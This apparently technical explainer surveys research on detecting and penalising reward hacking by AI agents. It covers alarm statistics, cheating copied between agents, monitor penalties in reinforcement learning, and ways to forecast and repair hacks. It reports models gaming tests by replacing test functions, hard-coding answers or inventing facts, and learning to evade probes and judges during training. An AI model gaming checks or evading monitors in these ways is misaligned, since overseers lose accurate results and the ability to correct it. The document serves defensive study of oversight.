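A single threshold worked much better here than it did for Sadhuka and colleagues. The quality of the scores may explain part of the difference, since Schirmer and colleagues used a newer scoring model for mathematics. When they replaced its scores with the answering model's own confidence, they detected only about 50% of wrong answers at a 30% limit, down from over 90%. An evaluator should probably improve the monitor's scores before adding a more complicated alarm.

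Schirmer and colleagues also tested E-valuator with the theoretical threshold of 1/α instead of a calibrated one. Its false-alarm rate exceeded the limits of 5% and 10% for one of the two models that solved the mathematics problems. This result supports setting the threshold from real trajectories.

One version of the simple monitor limits false alarms only on average over possible calibration sets. It needs 999 honest trajectories for a limit of 1 in 1,000, compared with 2,995 for 95% confidence in that limit. The same approach can instead limit missed detections to 1% if it has at least 99 known cases of cheating, but it then gives no control over false alarms, which can become very common. Neither study tested reward hacking, so their results are evidence about the statistics, not about how well such alarms would catch cheating agents.

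### Attempts that share causes

These sample sizes assume independent trajectories, but a model's attempts at the same task often succeed, cheat or look suspicious for the same reason. Suppose an evaluator collects 3,000 honest trajectories by running 100 tasks 30 times each. If the monitor's score depends almost entirely on the task, the evaluator has only about 100 independent cases. The data can then support an upper limit on the false alarm rate of about 3%, not 0.1%.

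*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) provides evidence of such shared causes. No agent cheated in any run on AIME 2025, a mathematics benchmark, but the paper's automated check flagged most runs on another benchmark, BFCL. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 accounted for 24 instances of cheating, and in 22 the agent wrote training data based on the test questions. A monitor might catch nearly all 22 or miss them all, depending on whether it recognises this method. Its detection rate on those cases would be weak evidence of how well it detects a different method.

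Evaluators can reduce this problem by using many different tasks and keeping all attempts at a task together when they split the data. Quan and colleagues kept attempts at identical prompts together, both when training their detectors and when calculating uncertainty.

Evaluators may also want an alarm for a change in a model's overall flag rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that such an alarm can stay within its false-alarm limit even when attempts depend on each other. This holds as long as the chance of a flag on each honest attempt, given everything before it, never exceeds a reference rate set in advance.

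An evaluator could bet that the flag rate has risen from a reference rate of 2.2% to 10%. The evidence starts at 1. Each flag multiplies it by 0.10/0.022 = 4.5, and each attempt without a flag multiplies it by 0.90/0.978 = 0.92. If the rate is 10%, the evidence should reach 100 after about 60 attempts. An honest agent has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, provided its chance of being flagged on each attempt is no more than 2.2%, whatever the earlier results. This condition would fail if the developer gave an honest agent a batch of tasks that required searching project histories, and the monitor flagged 10% of those attempts.

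The monitor can change too, for instance when its provider updates the underlying model. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested ways to detect changes in a language-model judge. When nothing had changed, a rolling z-test with no correction for repeated checking still raised false alarms in 75% of sequences on one dataset and 67% on another. An e-process raised false alarms in about 3% of such sequences and detected 83–100% of the real changes, depending on their type.

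### When one agent's cheating spreads

Agents that work together can also influence each other directly. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly using GPT-5.6 Luna and ImpossibleBench programming problems with a faulty test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a shared record showing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

Vaid then varied the information recorded about the same cheat. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. A cheat may therefore spread even after a monitor correctly rejects it, if other agents can still read it.

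Whether agents cheated also depended on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

When cheating spreads between agents, the number of cheats becomes much less predictable. Suppose 1,000 agents work alone and each has a 7% chance of cheating. The expected number of cheats is 70, with a standard deviation of 8, so 110 cheats has a z-score of about 5. Now suppose the agents work in 100 teams of ten, and in each team either everyone cheats or nobody does. The expected number is still 70, but the standard deviation is about 26, so 110 cheats has a z-score of about 1.6. An evaluator who ignored the teams might conclude that the model had become worse just because a few more teams than usual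 had copied a cheat.

In one experiment, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. But after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Keeping flagged work out of the shared record until someone has reviewed it might also help, but Vaid didn't test this.

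### Checking the monitor's flags

Vaid's experiments also show a good way to measure a monitor's errors. A program flagged possible cheats. Language models that weren't told the experimental condition then read every flagged submission and a random 10% of the others. In the first experiment, they confirmed 78% of the flags. After Vaid revised the program, they confirmed at least 99.4% in the next six experiments.

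Reviewers need to read a random sample of the unflagged attempts to estimate how many cheats the monitor missed. Suppose a monitor flags 200 of 10,000 attempts, and reviewers confirm 150 as cheating. They also read a random 980 of the other 9,800 and find two cheats, which suggests that the monitor missed about 20 in total and caught 88% of all cheats. Because the sample contains only two cheats, the number missed could be anywhere from about 5 to 73, and the detection rate could be between 67% and 96%. Humans should also review some cases, because a language-model reviewer may make the same mistakes as a language-model monitor.

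### Matching the threshold to the consequence

How sure an evaluator needs to be depends on the consequences of acting on a flag or ignoring it. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of a hack exceeds C/(C + L), where C is the cost of acting on a false alarm and L is the cost of ignoring a real hack. If repeating an honest attempt costs $2 and leaving a hack in the results does $18 of damage, the evaluator should repeat any attempt with more than a 10% chance of being a hack. That includes attempts flagged by the monitor whose flags are correct only 22% of the time.

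Repeating a flagged attempt is better than counting it as a failure. At a false-positive rate of 2.2%, counting flags as failures would reduce an honest model's score from 60% to 58.7%. But if the agent can try again after each flag, it may eventually cheat without the monitor noticing, so the evaluator should limit the number of repeats.

Reading flagged transcripts is also practical at a low positive predictive value. If 22% of flags are correct, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each finds a real hack about every 23 minutes. If the review confirms 95% of the real hacks and wrongly confirms 10% of the honest attempts, the share of correct flags rises from 22% to about 73%. Review by a second language model may raise this share less, because both models can misclassify the same honest action.

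When an agent can damage outside systems, the evaluator can instead accept many false alarms to limit missed detections, because a short pause for review does little harm compared with a break-in. Permanently ending a day-long run does more harm than pausing it, so it should require stronger evidence.

Withdrawing a benchmark score affects everyone who relies on it, so the evaluator needs to know how much cheating changed the result. Suppose a model passes 300 of 500 tasks and the monitor flags 20 of those passes. With a 2.2% false-positive rate and a 90% detection rate, the estimated share of hacked passes is

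(20/300 − 0.022) / (0.90 − 0.022) = 5.1%, or about 15 passes.

Removing the estimated cheats would reduce the score from 60% to about 57%. Like Chess.com's estimate for Titled Tuesday, this calculation doesn't show which passes were cheats. It also depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the true rate on these tasks is 6.7%, honest passes alone could account for all 20 flags.

The evaluator should therefore read all 20 flagged passes and a sample of the rest, then rerun the affected tasks with the exploit blocked. If the score changes only slightly, a correction may be enough. If many passes depended on the exploit, or the evaluator can't tell how many did, the evaluator is justified in withdrawing the score. FIDE can't replay a tournament without the suspected phone, so it has to require much stronger evidence from the statistics alone.

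## Monitoring agents while they are being trained

During training, a developer can take away reward for each attempt the monitor flags, so the flags change the model, unlike flags on a finished model's attempts. The monitor's error rates, measured before training, may no longer apply to the changed model.

Chess has a weak form of this feedback. A banned player may open a new account and cheat more carefully, which is one reason platforms keep their detection rules secret. But a player receives few verdicts and has to guess what caused each one. Honest players, whose moves are used to build the model of honest play, hardly change how they play. In a training run, a monitor can give a hundred thousand verdicts, and these affect the agent's honest behaviour as well as its cheating.

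### How a penalty enters the reward

In the kind of reinforcement learning discussed here, the model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the behaviour in the above-average attempts more likely and the behaviour in the others less likely. A monitor penalty changes each attempt's reward to

reward = verifier's reward − λ × monitor's score,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The monitor's score can be a flag (0 or 1) or any number in between.

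Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested such penalties on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments with a loophole:

- **Coding:** The model earned 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing the tests. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, and a model that defined its own function of that name replaced the real one.
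- **Medical chat:** The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, but also half a point for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess.
- **Biographies:** The reward gave double weight to the number of facts, so the model could gain by inventing them.

They trained the model ten times in each setting, each time with a different random seed, which changed the order of the tasks. A coding run had 400 steps of 256 attempts, or 102,400 attempts.

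One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The other was a larger language model that judged the answers. Wong and colleagues set both thresholds to target a false-positive rate of 5%. On held-out coding problems, the probe flagged 9.6% of honest answers and caught 51% of hacks, while the judge flagged 3.5% and caught 67%. The probe exceeded the target rate because its threshold was set using unrelated data about deception.

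With a penalty of 3 points per flag, the model still ended up hacking in most coding runs and solved far fewer problems than a model trained without the loophole. Models learned to evade some of the monitors during training.

The number of flags can fall without any drop in cheating. In one run with a more sensitive probe, the monitor at first flagged about 60% of attempts, although none were hacks. By step 400 it flagged almost none, because the penalty had changed how honest attempts scored.

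### Why random errors do less harm

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacks and preserved the model's ability to solve problems at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training had been equal or higher.

Suppose that two monitors each catch 90% of hacks before training. The first misses hacks at random, so every hack has a 10% chance of escaping, however the model writes it. The second misses only one rare kind of hack, which makes up 10% of the total, but it misses that kind every time. Training reinforces the kind that escapes. Once the model uses only that kind, the second monitor catches nothing, while the first still catches 90%. The second monitor's errors are correlated, meaning that similar hacks escape together, but a test before training would not distinguish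 it from the first.

With random errors, it is also possible to calculate which behaviour pays better. A successful hack earns 3.5 points from the verifier. If the monitor is 90% accurate, the hack loses 3 points nine times out of ten, so on average it earns

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

An honest attempt earns 0.5 points for compiling. Around the time hacking emerged, the model solved about 35% of problems, and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts. The average is therefore

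0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

An honest attempt earns more on average than a hack when the monitor's accuracy is above 1 − s/2, where s is the share of problems the model solves. For a success rate of 35%, the threshold is 82.5%. With a monitor that is 70% accurate, a hack earns 1.4 points on average and an honest attempt 0.65. Such a monitor still did as well as the real ones, which suggests that the real ones lost a lot of accuracy during training.

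The same formula helps explain why easier problems reduced hacking. Wong and colleagues used three training sets, on which the untrained model solved 20%, 38% and 49% of problems. The accuracy needed for honest work to earn more reward than hacking is 90% on the hardest set, 81% on the middle one and 76% on the easiest. Hacking became less common as the problems got easier, with or without a monitor. Without one, the model hacked in every run on the hardest set and in 60% of runs on the easiest.

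However, the average does not reflect what happens on the hardest problems. The training algorithm compares attempts at the same task, and on a problem that the model never solves, an honest attempt earns only 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 points. A hack still earns 0.8, so hacking remains the best option there even with a monitor that is 90% accurate. The penalty would have to exceed 3.75 points for an honest attempt to score higher.

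Real judges with similar scores before training also led to different results. Two language models, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, had nearly the same accuracy (86% and 85%), and each caught 67% of hacks. Yet models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. A developer choosing a monitor should therefore test it on attempts by a model that has already trained against it.

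### Labels for attempts as well as successes

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) got much better results from a monitor penalty. They collected 173,561 trajectories in which Qwen3-8B worked on programming-contest problems, with up to three tries at each. The agent could edit the visible tests in some trajectories and only read them in others. Hidden tests showed whether its solutions worked.

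Each trajectory has two labels. The first records whether the agent attempted a shortcut, such as weakening a test or hard-coding the expected answers. The second records whether the shortcut got the solution past the visible tests while it failed the hidden ones. If an agent deletes one failing test but another still fails, it has attempted a shortcut without success.

A detector that learns only from successful shortcuts treats a failed attempt as an example of honest work. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained this way recognised attempted shortcuts with AUROCs between 0.13 and 0.65, compared with 0.95 to 0.998 for detectors trained on attempts. An AUROC of 0.13 means that the detector usually rated honest work as more suspicious than an attempted shortcut.

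The best detector that did not need to run the language model again combined the model's internal activations with simple features of the final files. It had an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 99% of shortcuts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Jiang and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each problem, so a detector could not do well just by recognising which problems were easy to cheat on.

The training penalty used two simpler detectors that read only the activations and had AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.987. The agent earned 1 point for passing the visible tests, which it could not edit. Without a penalty, 82–91% of passing solutions cheated. With a penalty (λ = 2 or 10), that share fell to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. Only 16–17% of attempts were honest passes that also passed the hidden tests, so a large share of the honest passes failed the hidden tests.

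The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. These results come from training on a mixture of sound problems and problems with a faulty test that no honest solution can pass. The second column assumes that the monitor gives a cheating solution a score of 0.9, close to the average in the runs with weaker penalties:

| λ | Reward for a cheating pass | Cheating share of passes | Honest passes per attempt |
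|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | −8 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

An honest failure earns roughly 0, so when λ is 0.5, an agent facing a faulty test still gains by cheating, even if the monitor detects every cheat. In longer runs, the share of cheating reached 95% with λ at 0.5 but eventually fell to 0 with λ at 1.

A large penalty makes false alarms more harmful. Jiang and colleagues also tested a probe that read the model's activations after the model was asked whether it had responded truthfully. With λ at 10, this probe took an average of 1.99 points from honest passing solutions, which earned only 1 point from the verifier. Over ten longer runs, the share of attempts with no solution rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360, and honest passes fell to 2%. With one of the activation-only detectors as the penalty,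 honest passes lost only 0.05 points on average, and about a fifth of attempts had no solution at the end.

The probe gave only 2.9% of honest passes a score of 0.5 or more, so an ordinary false-positive rate would not have predicted this collapse. Many smaller scores, multiplied by 10, still added up to a large penalty. The share of passes that involved cheating would not have revealed the collapse either, because the few remaining passes were all honest. Developers who use a continuous penalty therefore need to measure the average score of honest work and how many tasks the model still solves. A version of the probe trained on more complete labels avoided the collapse.

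### Why the two studies disagree

One difference is the size of the penalty. Wong and colleagues usually subtracted as much as a correct solution earned, while HackTrace got its best results by subtracting two to ten times as much. When the penalty in HackTrace equalled the reward for passing, 30% of passes over the first 120 steps still came from cheating. But a larger penalty might not have solved the problem for Wong and colleagues. When they doubled it and made it proportional to the probe's score, the model collapsed into worthless answers in 40% of runs.

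The monitors also had different training data. Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on 133,009 trajectories from the same model on similar problems, including the kinds of shortcut the model later used. Wong and colleagues trained their main coding probe on unrelated examples of deception and gave the judge only a general description of reward hacking. They also trained a probe on outputs from three of their own hacking runs, which a developer can do only after seeing the hack. This probe suppressed hacking in repeats of those three runs and in seven new runs, although the new runs showed signs of evasion.

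HackTrace's models also had far fewer chances to find a weakness. Its main runs had 960 attempts each (120 steps of eight), less than a hundredth of the number in Wong and colleagues' coding runs. The longest had 2,880.

Finally, the prompt in HackTrace openly permitted shortcuts. It told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and the version used in training said recognising the example inputs counted as success. In 93% of the cheating solutions that Jiang and colleagues examined with read-only tests, a code comment named the shortcut. Of the 4,000 trajectories they collected with a neutral prompt, only 37 contained a shortcut. Their detectors caught 70–87% of these while flagging at most 0.4% of honest attempts. This suggests detection doesn't depend entirely on the permissive prompt, but all the penalty runs used that prompt.

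HackTrace therefore shows that a strong penalty from a well-trained monitor can work in short runs. The results of Wong and colleagues are a better guide to the risk in long runs, especially when the developer doesn't know in advance what the hack will look like. Both studies used small models, and larger ones may find a monitor's weaknesses sooner.

### Detecting the start of hacking in a run

A developer can tell that a run has gone wrong without classifying every attempt correctly. If 3% of the attempts that pass at some stage are hacks, a random sample of 100 passing attempts has a 95% chance of containing at least one hack, so carefully reviewing a small sample can reveal a problem that the training monitor misses.

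Another approach is to compare the reward used in training with a better measure of quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment for this comparison called CHERRL. A language model grades answers to open-ended questions against a rubric, or list of criteria, and this grade is the clean reward. A second judge adds 0.5 points whenever an answer contains a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. The total is the proxy reward, which the model being trained learns to maximise.

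The average gap between the two rewards is 0.5 times the share of answers with the feature, so a gap of 0.2 means that 40% of answers contain it. To find when hacking began, the researchers look for the first step at which the gap is large and the feature is also common among the highest-scoring answers. They smooth both measures, try 12 pairs of thresholds and choose the step that comes up most often. The spread of the 12 results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

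Qwen3-4B was trained on two datasets, one of health questions and one of general instructions, with a bonus for one of four features in each run. Six of the eight combinations led to hacking. It began earliest, at step 68, in the run that rewarded blessings in health answers, and latest, at step 478, in the run that rewarded self-praise in the general tasks. Hacking generally began sooner with features that already tended to accompany good answers, though six runs are weak evidence for a general rule.

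Ordinary training has no clean reward, but a developer can approximate one by running a more resource-intensive verifier on a sample of attempts. For coding tasks, the verifier could be a set of hidden tests. Honest programs also do worse on harder hidden tests, so a widening gap between the training reward and the hidden-test score is better evidence of hacking than the gap itself.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a language-model agent could use training logs to find when the hacking began, without seeing the clean reward. The agent compared early and late answers, proposed a possible shortcut and then searched for the step where it became common. The better version of the agent was off by 20 steps on average and 82 at worst. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A rise in self-congratulatory answers from almost none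 to most is conspicuous, even though a single one may seem harmless. All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't provide a false-positive rate.

### Forecasting hacking before training

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to predict hacking before a run begins. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. Their simulator gives each task three probabilities, for a correct solution, a hack and anything else. It then repeats two operations:

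1. Draw a set of attempts from the current probabilities.
2. Update the probabilities on every task, using effects learned from earlier training runs. A rewarded hack on one task can make hacking more likely on others.

Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range of possible onsets. The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict onset under eight training plans for a model with 4 billion. The median error was 11.3%, and the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the plans was 0.85. Using five real runs of each plan to predict five further runs was less accurate, with a median error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varies so much from run to run.

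When hacking took over depended on several choices, including the number of attempts per task, and not just on how often the model hacked before training. If a model hacks 1% of the time, the chance of at least one hack is 15% in 16 attempts and 47% in 64. Once a hack appears and earns a high reward, training can reinforce it. In the experiments, more attempts per task could make hacking take over earlier.

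Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four new task orders. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these than with four ordinary orders. Hacking began sooner when the easy problems came first, although Wong and colleagues found that an easier set of problems reduced hacking. Both results make sense if hacking spreads where honest solutions are rare, since an easy-first order groups the hardest problems at the end.

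A developer could use such a forecast to decide when to check most closely and when to save copies of the model. But the simulator requires earlier runs on the same pool of tasks and a detector that can label the hacks in them. It can't predict a hack that nobody has seen. Delaying the onset of a hack also doesn't remove the loophole.

### Dropping, penalizing and repairing

A developer who finds a hack can drop the flagged attempt from training instead of penalizing it. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a coding problem, consisting of one hack, one honest solution and two honest failures. With the rewards that Wong and colleagues used, and perfect detection, these are the differences from the group's average reward:

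| Treatment of the hack | Hack | Honest solution | Each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Dropped | 0 | +2 | −1 |
| Penalized by 3 points | −0.75 | +2.25 | −0.75 |

A positive number makes the behaviour more likely. The real algorithm also rescales these differences without changing their signs. Dropping the hack stops training from reinforcing it, while the penalty discourages it. This matters when the monitor misses some hacks. If it catches nine out of ten and the developer drops them, the tenth still gets full reward, with nothing to offset it. Penalties for the nine caught hacks can outweigh that reward.

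The advantage of dropping attempts is that the model learns less about the monitor. When Wong and colleagues dropped the attempts that a probe had flagged, they no longer saw the change in activations that had indicated evasion, but hacking still emerged. Dropping the attempts flagged by a language-model judge brought no benefit.

Dropping hacks from training can fail to prevent hacking even with perfect labels. When Wong and colleagues dropped every true hack, the model still learned to hack in four of ten runs. They counted an attempt as a hack only if it replaced the test function and did not otherwise solve the problem. Attempts that replaced the function and also solved the problem stayed in training and earned full reward, which reinforced replacing the function. HackTrace's label for attempted shortcuts would be a better basis for deciding what to drop.

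Repairing the task removes the reward for the hack, so it doesn't depend on catching each attempt. In the biography environment, the repair was to stop giving double weight to the number of facts. These are the shares of factual claims that the verifier could confirm from Wikipedia:

| Training | Confirmed claims |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23% |
| Flawed reward, no monitor | 11% |
| Flawed reward, original judge | 9% |
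| Flawed reward, improved judge | 32% |
| Repaired reward | 49% |

The improved setup used a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier subjects. It nearly eliminated hacking as Wong and colleagues defined it, but the repaired reward still produced much more accurate biographies.

A developer who can repair a known loophole should therefore do that first. But Deng and colleagues, citing Anthropic, write that loopholes have begun to appear faster than developers can fix them or filter out the hacks. Penalties are most useful for the hacks that remain. As those become rarer, a larger share of the monitor's flags will be false alarms, so a penalty that helped early in training may later do more harm than good.

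### Keeping one monitor out of training

A developer can also run a second monitor that doesn't affect the reward and use it only to check the first. Training then puts no direct pressure on the model to evade the second monitor. That monitor is less useful, though, if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

In one HackTrace experiment, Jiang and colleagues penalized the model during training using a detector based on the words in its code. The detector's AUROC on the model's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, and it gave low scores to 339 of 344 shortcuts. A second detector, which was based on the model's activations and was not used in that training, flagged 96% of these shortcuts.

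Wong and colleagues found much less protection when the monitors were similar. In three runs with Qwen3 235B as the judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other language-model judges fell by 30–34%, even though they were not used in training. Using a different company's model is therefore not enough to make a check independent. It is better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as activations, hidden tests, a log of file access and human review of a random sample.

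The withheld monitor also loses some of its value if the developer uses it to choose between runs. Suppose it misses 5% of runs in which the model hacks, and the developer discards every run that it flags and starts again. If the model hacks in every run, there is a 40% chance that the monitor will miss one of the first ten. The developer will then have selected a model that the monitor fails to catch, even though the training algorithm never used the monitor's scores. After each failed check, the developer should find and repair the cause before starting again, and reserve another check for the final model.
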